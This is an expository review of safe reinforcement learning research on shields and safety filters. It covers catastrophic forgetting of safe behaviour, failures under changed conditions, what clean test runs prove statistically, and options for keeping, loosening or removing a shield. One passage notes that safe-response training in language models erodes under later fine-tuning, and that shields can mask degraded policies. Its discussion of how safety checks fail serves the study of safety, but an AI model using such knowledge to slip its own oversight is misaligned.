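*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described this kind of forgetting in DQN. In its simplest example, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the top. DQN soon learns to turn back in time, but with further training it drifts into always moving uphill and falls off. A large penalty for falling does not prevent this, because DQN learns from a store of past experience, and once the falls have dropped out of the store, nothing in the data discourages another.

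An agent trained behind a shield may be especially prone to forgetting safe behaviour, since the shield keeps violations out of its experience from the start. A successful fade-out has a similar effect. Carr and colleagues' agents committed so few violations by the end that further training would have given them almost no reminders of what to avoid.

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues train a second network to predict when a catastrophe is near. It learns from a permanent store of the states that came just before past catastrophes, and its predictions lower the agent's value estimates for dangerous states. On the hill, all agents with the second network stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, they scored higher than agents without it but lost lives about as often.

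Missing data may not be the only cause. Lipton and colleagues also tried training DQN more often on its past catastrophes, but it did no better than ordinary DQN. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes another possible cause, churn, in which an update based on one batch of states also changes the network's output in states outside it. PPO limits how far each update may move the policy, but this limit can fail in states outside the batch, including ones the agent has already learned to handle. Freezing the network stops both churn and forgetting, so the Pong table can't distinguish their effects.

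### Safe behaviour after a change of task

Recent experiments test whether agents keep following a safety rule while they learn something new. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, and then repeated the sequence. Throughout, the arm had to avoid tipping a coffee mug that stood in its way. It had no shield and learned with CPO, an algorithm that tries to keep expected safety violations below a limit.

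Violations jumped when the arm switched from the tap task to the button task. They jumped again when it later returned to the button task, even though it had already learned that task and the rule about the mug had not changed.

Another method, Safe EWC, avoided these jumps. It subtracts the cost of violations from the reward and penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. But it completed 14 per cent of its tasks, against 85 per cent for CPO. An arm that rarely gets as far as pushing the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug, so Safe EWC's better record is weak evidence that it retained the safe behaviour.

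The trade-off is sometimes milder. When a running robot had to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining its legs, Safe EWC had slightly fewer violations and earned slightly more reward than CPO, though the results varied a lot between runs. An earlier paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), found that protecting important weights without penalising violations reduced forgetting, but the agents ignored safety in pursuit of reward.

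In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured how much safety a completely safe policy loses when it is retrained. Their agents first learned to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 16 cells with holes in it, and then trained on a second lake with the holes in different places. Back on the first lake, only one agent in ten still avoided the holes, even though the agents' input included which lake they were on. A penalty on changing important weights raised this to six in ten.

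In Anisimov and colleagues' second game, agents collect apples and must avoid poisoned ones. After retraining, every agent still followed a safe route in the original layout. But on average, they would have made a forbidden move in 7 per cent of the states where one was possible. Their usual routes did not pass through those states, so ordinary test episodes could not reveal the problem. The researchers warn that a shield "may mask catastrophic forgetting", because it corrects the agent's actions while the underlying policy deteriorates.

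Their own method calculates a range for each network weight so that any policy whose weights are all within range is safe in a listed set of dangerous states. If an update moves a weight outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest limit. A policy counts as safe in a state if the $k$ permitted actions there have a combined probability above $k/(k+1)$. At least one of them must then have a probability above $1/(k+1)$, while every forbidden action has a lower one, so the most probable action is permitted. All the retrained agents stayed safe in the original layouts and did as well in the new ones as agents without this restriction.

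The proof requires a complete list of dangerous states and actions, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. For a small grid, the shield's table could supply the list, so a designer might use it to limit training after switching the shield off. The guarantee would still cover only the original layout, and on a new lake the agent has to learn where the holes are.

Forgetting of this kind also affects language models. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that when models have been trained with reinforcement learning to respond safely to harmful prompts, later fine-tuning on other data erodes this behaviour. The paper's modified training method reduces this erosion.

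### Larger teams and unfamiliar maps

Freezing the network prevents forgetting, but the agent's surroundings can still change. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* tested this with policies trained in teams of three robots to imitate a safety filter, running them without the filter in teams of up to twenty. There were no collisions with up to eight robots. With random starting points and goals, collisions occurred in less than 1 per cent of episodes with up to sixteen robots and in 3.3 per cent with twenty. In a harder layout, where all the robots start on a circle and cross the middle, collisions appeared in teams of more than twelve.

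Tests with the original team size did not show which policies would work with a larger team. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision in tests without the filter.

| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| IQL with distillation (the full method) | 0% | 7.0% |
| The same, distillation weight doubled | 0% | 1.3% |
| The same, distillation weight cut to a fifth | 0% | 36.0% |
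| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |
| IQL without distillation | 8.0% | 100% |

The first five methods all had perfect records in the training setting, but their collision rates in the larger team ranged from 1.3 to 36 per cent. The training loss did not predict collisions in larger teams either, because it covers only states from the original setting. When the five-robot team with a loss of 0.012 grew to sixteen robots, its collision rate rose from 0.7 to 16.3 per cent.

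A change of surroundings can cause failures even when the filter stays on. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk around obstacles with a filter that checks whether the robot could still stop in time. On the training maps, the robot reached its goal in 99.7 per cent of episodes with the filter and 95.1 per cent without it, which suggests that it depended only mildly on the filter. On three new maps, increasingly unlike the training ones, it succeeded in 98.8, 88.6 and 61.4 per cent of episodes with the filter on. The most difficult map had narrower gaps and obstacles of new sizes and shapes. In real-world tests on two layouts, the robot succeeded in 73 and 77 per cent of trials, with 30 trials on each layout.

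In the same tests, a rival method, SEA-Nav, lost only 1.5 percentage points on the training maps when its filter was off, but it failed every episode on the hardest new map even with its filter on. A small loss in a shield-off test therefore doesn't show that an agent will do well on new maps. Cinun and Hu tested without the filter only on the training maps, so it is unknown how removing it would affect performance on an unfamiliar map.

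When Cinun and Hu trained the robot without its penalty for filter corrections, its success rate with the filter on rose from 61.4 to 76.2 per cent on the most difficult map, but fell from 98.8 to 95.6 per cent on the easiest new map. A penalty that prepares an agent to work without its filter in familiar settings may therefore make the agent and filter together less robust in other settings.

### Eighteen quadrotor flights

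*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* also tested its policies on small real quadrotors without retraining. Sixteen flights used three drones, which had a view of the whole scene in eight flights and only local sensing in the other eight. Two more flights used five drones with local sensing. In 17 of the 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

In the other flight, the obstacles stood in a tight row, and two drones met in the central opening. The policy steered them towards each other until they touched. The drones were following their commands accurately, so the policy caused the collision, not the hardware. It was the only flight with that layout.

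These flights were easier than ordinary outdoor flying. A motion-capture system measured the drones' positions, a laptop ran the policies, and the drones flew at a fixed height in a scaled-down arena at reduced speed. The obstacles were stacks of buckets, except in three flights where they were virtual. Even if all 18 flights were equally difficult, one failure among them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24 per cent.

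### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose an agent has an accident with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ episodes without an accident is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The local-sensing policies in the distillation paper had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes in their training settings. If the episodes are independent and all have the same collision risk, the 95% upper confidence limit on that risk is about 1 in 600 per episode.

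Showing that the accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without an accident. If one accident happens, the number needed rises to about 47,000. This is practical in a simulator, but the quadrotor flights lasted about 12 seconds each, so 30,000 of them would take 100 hours in the air, not counting battery changes and repairs.

An agent that meets the target can easily fail such a test. If its true accident rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 episodes without an accident. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 600,000. A designer who expects the agent's accident rate to be only slightly below the permitted rate should plan a longer test that allows for a few accidents.

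### Why pooling policies weakens the result

The 1,800 episodes tested 18 policies, from three training runs in each of six settings, with 100 episodes per run. A third of the episodes had only one robot, although the paper's abstract describes them all as having multiple robots. For the other 1,200, in which robots could collide with each other, the upper limit is 1 in 400.

Pooling the test episodes gives an upper limit on the average accident rate of the tested policies. A designer who deploys one of them needs a limit for that policy, and 100 episodes without an accident show only that its rate is probably below 3 per cent. For example, if seventeen of the policies never had accidents and the eighteenth had one in every 50 episodes on average, the eighteenth would still have a 13 per cent chance of completing its 100 episodes without an accident.

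If the designer trains a new policy by the same method, the number of training runs matters more than the number of episodes. After three good runs in one setting, up to 63 per cent of runs could still turn out badly, by the same 95 per cent standard. More episodes with the same three policies would not lower this figure. Variation between runs is a realistic concern, because identically trained agents differed widely in the docking experiments.

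### What to measure before removing a shield

A designer can collect much of the evidence while the shield is still on, without risking the accidents it prevents. Each blocked action is an attempted violation, and Saunders and colleagues use the number of attempts to estimate how many violations would occur without blocking. The estimate is imperfect because the shield changes what happens after a blocked action. In Pong, the classifier moved the paddle up and the game went on, so one episode could contain several attempts. The share of episodes with at least one attempt is easier to interpret because it is an upper limit on how much removing the shield can add to the failure rate.

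The count should come from the version of the agent that will run without the shield. In Pong, the agent attempted a forbidden action about once in 166 frames while the person was supervising it, but about once in 100,000 frames after it had learned the rule. An average over all of training would make the final agent look far more dangerous than it is. The log must also include violations that the shield failed to block. In Road Runner, a count of blocked actions alone would have left out the deaths in the corner.

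A designer who removes the shield should also state whether the agent will keep learning. If the agent is frozen, test results still apply as long as conditions stay the same. If it keeps learning, the results soon go out of date, and risk can be high for short periods even when the average is low. The Pong agents also received a penalty for each blocked attempt, so they could relearn the rule without breaking it. Once the shield is gone, an agent that forgets the rule can relearn it only after breaking it, and only if something detects and penalises the violation.

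Testers need to repeat the same measurements in changed conditions, such as larger teams, narrower gaps and unfamiliar maps, preferably with the shield on first. Rare conditions can account for most of the total risk. Suppose a robot never collides on ordinary trips, but 1 per cent of its trips are through crowds, and it collides on 3.3 per cent of them. Its overall rate is then about 1 collision in 3,000 trips, more than three times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

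## Studies that keep the shield and loosen it instead

A designer who keeps the shield needs less of this testing, because the shield still catches the policy's rare mistakes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that keeping a shield does not reduce the agent's reward in the long run if the shield is permissive enough. This addresses the common objection that an agent barred from certain actions will end up with a worse policy. If a shield is too strict for the theorem to apply, the designer can often loosen it without removing it.

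### The permissive-filter theorem

The theorem concerns failures that must never happen. It starts from the largest set of states in which an agent can stay safe forever, which corresponds to the winning region of a table-based shield. An action is safe if it can lead only to states in this set. A perfect filter $\phi$ replaces each unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

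Let $V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, that any policy can earn from state $s$ without ever taking an unsafe action. Let $V^*_{\phi}(s)$ be the highest that an agent can earn behind the filter. The central result is that, for every state in the safe set,

$$V^*_{\phi}(s)=V^*_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The theorem also guarantees that the agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does, and that the usual convergence proofs still apply, as they do for any fixed shield. Under the same theorem, if training stops a little short of the best filtered reward, the agent and its filter together fall short of the best safe policy by at most that amount.

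The proof compares the best single step in the two problems:

$$\max_{a}\bigl[r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\bigr]=\max_{a\text{ safe}}\bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\bigr].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. On the left side, the agent may propose any action, but the filter outputs only safe ones. The agent can execute any safe action by proposing it, so both sides maximize over the same set of executed actions. The optimal value function is the only bounded function that equals this maximum in every state, so it is the same for both problems.

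Action aliasing, where several proposed actions lead to the same corrected action, does no harm here. The agent could also have proposed the corrected action directly, so it loses no safe option.

The theorem holds only while the filter stays on. It also compares the agent with the best policy that has no chance of failure. If occasional failures are tolerable, a policy that takes small risks may earn more reward, as the unshielded rover did in very short episodes.

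The other assumptions are that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the environment's rules stay the same over time, and that a perfect filter exists. The last assumption is hard to meet. If gusts of wind have no upper limit, every state of a drone may carry a tiny chance of a crash, in which case the safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply. The same proof works for a filter stricter than the perfect one, but the agent can then only match the best policy that filter permits, so it loses any extra reward the forbidden actions would have earned.

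### Tests with approximate filters

Computing such a filter exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. The researchers tested their idea on two tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, where the car's sensors produce 40 numbers in one task and 72 in the other. They therefore trained a backup policy and a network that estimates how safe a state is, and built two filters from them.

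The value-based filter overrides the agent when the network's estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and allows the action if the car could stop. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point in a walled square with four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle without crossing the walls. The researchers trained SAC agents behind each filter and compared them with CPO agents and with unfiltered SAC agents, whose episodes ended at a violation. They ran training five times for each method.

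Agents trained with the rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. Those trained with the value-based filter had some, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. In Goal, the filtered and unfiltered SAC agents finished with about the same reward, and CPO reached that level only after much longer training. In Circle, the agents with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more reward than all the others.

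The filtered agent's higher score in Circle goes beyond the theorem, which guarantees only equal performance. An unfiltered agent can do everything a filtered one can, so its lower score means it had not found the best policy. The filter probably helped by keeping the car away from the walls, so more of its experience came from useful driving. This agrees with the earlier experiments on learning speed but only indirectly supports a claim about long-run performance.

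The count of zero violations also leaves out any failures while the backup policy was learning. That took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 for the Goal task and 150,000 for Circle, though a designer can reuse a filter for other tasks with the same dangers without repeating this training. The researchers chose the value-based filter's threshold by its results on these same tasks, so those results probably make the filter look slightly better than it is.

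### Robots that learn to work with their filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to games between two robots. If both players have perfect filters and their strategies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy. The result does not cover an opponent that uses unsafe strategies.

The experiments used four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. In the symmetric game, each robot tried to reach the other's end first, and in the asymmetric game, one robot attacked while the other defended. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force such failures, then trained the playing policy with the filter active. They compared this policy with policies trained without a filter, which they tested both as they were and with the same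 filter added after training.

| Training | Filter in the test | Symmetric game: won / no violation | Asymmetric game: won / no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | Yes | 76.5% / 90.0% | 77.5% / 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | No | 56.0% / 84.2% | 68.1% / 69.7% |
| Episode ends at a violation | Yes | 51.3% / 87.6% | 46.0% / 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | No | 52.8% / 75.9% | 51.4% / 68.9% |
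| Fixed penalty for violations | Yes | 53.5% / 89.2% | 41.6% / 76.6% |
| Self-adjusting penalty | No | 37.2% / 69.1% | 63.0% / 67.6% |
| Self-adjusting penalty | Yes | 44.6% / 91.5% | 49.5% / 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter made the other robots about as safe as the one trained with it, but they hardly won more often. In the asymmetric game, all three methods in the table won less often with the filter. The win rate of one fell by 22 percentage points, and it did not become safer. The researchers explain that these policies had not been trained with the filter, so they kept choosing moves that it had to interrupt.

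These results show that adding a filter after training does harm, as removing one did in the shield-off tests. In both cases, the policy has adapted to different conditions from those it meets in use. The researchers did not run their own robot with its filter off, so how much the robot depends on the filter is unknown.

Even with the filter on, the robot broke a rule in about one game in ten, because a learned filter only approximates a perfect one. Against a human, the real robot succeeded in seven of ten games as attacker and seven of ten as defender. It broke rules in two of the games it attacked and one of the games it defended. A robot trained with CPO defended in ten games without breaking a rule, but only because it crossed the field passively, and the human scored every time.

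### An ablation with no shield in training or in use

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, study agents that choose both a control command and how long to wait before the next decision. Longer waits reduce communication but make the machine more likely to lose balance. Their run time assurance predicts how far the machine will have tilted by the next decision. If the predicted tilt is too large, it substitutes a backup controller's command and the shortest wait. During training, the agent also loses 100 points for each override.

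Removing the shield and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the shield is essential. They do not state outright when the shield was missing, and that determines whether the result applies to removing a shield after training.

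Two details indicate that the shield was missing in both training and the tests. A penalty affects only an agent that is still learning, so disabling it for a trained agent would be pointless. The results for a drone in three dimensions are stronger evidence. The shielded agent triggered its shield on 0 per cent of steps in 100 test episodes, so switching the shield off would have changed almost nothing. Yet the agent without a shield waited 0.310 seconds instead of 0.302 and rolled about twice as much, so it must have been a different agent, trained without a shield.

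The ablation is therefore evidence that a shield helps an agent learn, but not that a trained agent needs one. The three-dimensional drone would have flown those tests much the same way without the shield.

The robustness tests in *Learning When to Act* make a better case for keeping the shield, because they show that a shield that seems almost redundant in normal conditions can be needed often when conditions change. One pendulum agent needed its shield on 0.04 per cent of steps in normal conditions. Under a constant push equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque, the shield took over on 88.5 per cent of steps, and every episode still ended safely. Another agent never needed its shield at the mass it had trained with, but needed it on 30 per cent of steps when the pendulum was 30 per cent lighter. Training with varied masses removed this sensitivity to mass.

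A shield that stays on can still lack a safety guarantee. For the three-dimensional drone, the safety proof fails because the backup controller cannot update often enough. With a decision every 0.04 seconds, some small errors grow by about 19 per cent per step in the proof's simplified model. Haroon and colleagues deliberately left this flaw in to see whether the trained policy would stay safe without the proof. The policy stayed safe in all their tests, but the shield hardly had to act.

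### Lowering the threshold when progress stalls

A designer can loosen a shield by letting it tolerate more risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, measure each action's risk against that of the safest action available. Their shield permits action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta\cdot\text{risk}(s,a)\;\le\;\min_{b}\,\text{risk}(s,b),$$

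where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. If the safest action carries a 2 per cent risk, a $\delta$ of 0.5 permits risks of up to 4 per cent, and a $\delta$ of 0.1 permits up to 20 per cent. At 1 only the safest actions remain, and at 0 the shield blocks nothing.

When the agent stops making progress on its task, a rule called iterative weakening lowers $\delta$ by a small step. Once progress resumes, $\delta$ returns to its old value. The shield stores the risks in a table, so changing $\delta$ needs no new computation.

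If some action carries no risk, the right side of the formula is zero, and the shield blocks every risky action for any $\delta$ above 0. Lowering $\delta$ then has no effect until it reaches 0, which turns the shield off entirely. An agent that can wait in a perfectly safe corner could therefore remain stuck there. A rule based on the difference between two risks, like SAILR's, would loosen gradually in the same situation.

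While $\delta$ is above 0, an action's risk can be at most $1/\delta$ times the lowest risk available to the agent. This bound assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. In the experiments it covers only the next ten steps, so it does not limit the total risk over a long episode. Loosening the shield when the agent is stuck is also questionable, because being stuck is no sign that the agent has become safer.

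Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Over 300 training episodes in the smallest maze, shielded agents won 84 per cent of games and unshielded ones 4 per cent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither won a game, because the ghosts can surround Pac-Man in ways that a shield looking ten steps ahead cannot prevent. The shield still raised the average score there from −129 to 340. All these shields used weakening, and the study did not compare them with shields that had a fixed threshold, so how much weakening contributed is unknown.

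Another way to loosen a shield is to use it only in dangerous places, which saves computation and leaves the agent free to act elsewhere. In one study of a warehouse with several fork-lift trucks, most of the danger was near the exit. The agent finished 16 per cent of its training episodes successfully without a shield, 31 per cent when the shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71 per cent when it covered eight. Covering more than eight added little.

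### Recomputing the shield as knowledge improves

Sometimes a shield is strict only because its designer does not know the environment well. Brorholt and colleagues' shield keeps its risk limit fixed and narrows its range for each transition probability as data arrive. One of their methods computes the range with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. After $N$ trials of an action, the range extends on either side of the observed frequency by

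$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. For a model with 100 possible transitions and a total error chance of 1 per cent, $\beta$ is 0.0001. The margin is then 22 percentage points after 100 trials and 2.2 after 10,000.

Brorholt and colleagues compare two ways of using the ranges. A robust shield, the cautious kind already described, assumes the worst values in them. An optimistic shield assumes the best values, so it permits doubtful actions and the agent soon gathers data about them. With the robust shield, the designer can say with a known level of confidence that the risk estimates are pessimistic enough. The optimistic shield lacks this assurance but allows faster exploration.

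Like Jansen and colleagues' shield, neither version limits the total risk over a long episode.

This method needs a list of every possible transition, which is infeasible for a walking robot. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Dyna-SAuR, that needs only a definition of failure and some initial data. It trains several networks to predict the robot's next state, and treats the prediction as uncertain where the networks disagree. A filter then learns, using only these predictions, to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. The control policy collects new data with the filter active, which improves the predictions, so the next filter can permit more actions.

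The filter network outputs a vector $u$ whose direction determines which commands to block and whose length determines how many. For a car with one control, where −1 is full braking and 1 is full throttle, a negative $u$ permits accelerations up to $1-2|u|$. An output of −0.7 gives the limit of −0.4 from the earlier example, and an output of −0.3 raises the limit to 0.4. The filter receives a reward for each step that stays safe and predictable, and its training objective includes a penalty proportional to the length of $u$, which discourages it from being stricter than necessary.

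Dyna-SAuR aims for a high probability of safety over a limited number of steps, and only to the extent that its learned model is accurate where its estimated uncertainty is low. Eisele and colleagues point out that a guarantee for all time is impossible when disturbances have no upper limit. On a cart-pole task and a simulated walking robot, their agents had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than agents trained with established methods, and performed at least as well.

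### Sharing control and phasing a shield in

A filter can also mix the agent's command $u$ with a safe command $b$ from the backup policy. The machine then executes $\lambda u+(1-\lambda)b$, where $\lambda$ is the agent's share of control. The largest safe share is 0.3 when the car's limit is −0.4, the agent proposes full throttle and the backup policy commands full braking. If the safe commands form a convex region that contains $b$, the filter can always find a safe share, and it can leave a safe proposal unchanged by setting $\lambda$ to 1. A schedule that raises $\lambda$ regardless of the situation removes this guarantee. With a share of 0.5, for example, this car would coast towards the wall at constant speed.

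*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* phases its shield in during training, whereas all these methods loosen theirs. Its latent shield predicts the consequences of an action with a model learned from the agent's own experience. The shield is introduced gradually because early predictions are poor and could block useful exploration, but this leaves the agent unprotected when its policy is at its worst. Dyna-SAuR also has little information at the start of training but treats uncertain regions as dangerous, which is the better choice if early accidents matter. Phasing the shield in makes sense mainly in a simulator, for an agent that will keep its shield afterwards.

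### Why some designers still remove the shield

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which is rarely available. Exact methods work only for small systems, and the learned filters in the robot game let violations through. An imperfect filter may also be over-protective, so keeping it can still lower the agent's reward. These flaws are a poor reason to do without a shield, though, because the value-based filter in Safety Gymnasium was imperfect and still reduced violations.

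Speed is a better reason to remove the shield from large teams of robots, because their joint filter takes much longer to compute. But the robot in the touchdown game ran its policy and filter 50 times a second on a small onboard computer, so a designer should measure the delay before removing the shield.

The strongest argument against keeping the filter is that it may need information that is unavailable outside the experiment. In the touchdown game, the filter needed the opponent's position and movement, which came from two tracking stations beside the field and a tracker attached to the human. Pedestrians in a street do not carry trackers, so unless a substitute filter can work from the robot's own sensors, the policy has to be safe by itself.

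The table compares the main options for an agent that has trained behind a shield.

| Option | Guarantee | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shield | As strong as the shield's model, sensors and backup policy | Computation and sensing for as long as the agent runs, and lost reward if the shield is over-protective | Errors in the shield, and conditions that its model leaves out |
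| Loosen the shield | A weaker limit on risk, or the same limit with less margin for error, often only for the next few steps | The same running costs, sometimes with repeated recomputation or retraining | Small permitted risks that add up, and loosening before the agent or the model is ready |
| Fade the shield out | None once the shield is off | Violations during the fade, or a simulator good enough to have them in | Mistakes that the policy still makes, forgetting if it keeps learning, and unfamiliar conditions |
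| Distil the shield into the policy | At most a bound that depends on how well the training states cover those met in use | A filter that can correct any state the designer invents, and extra training | Situations that the training states missed or the agent's sensors cannot detect |
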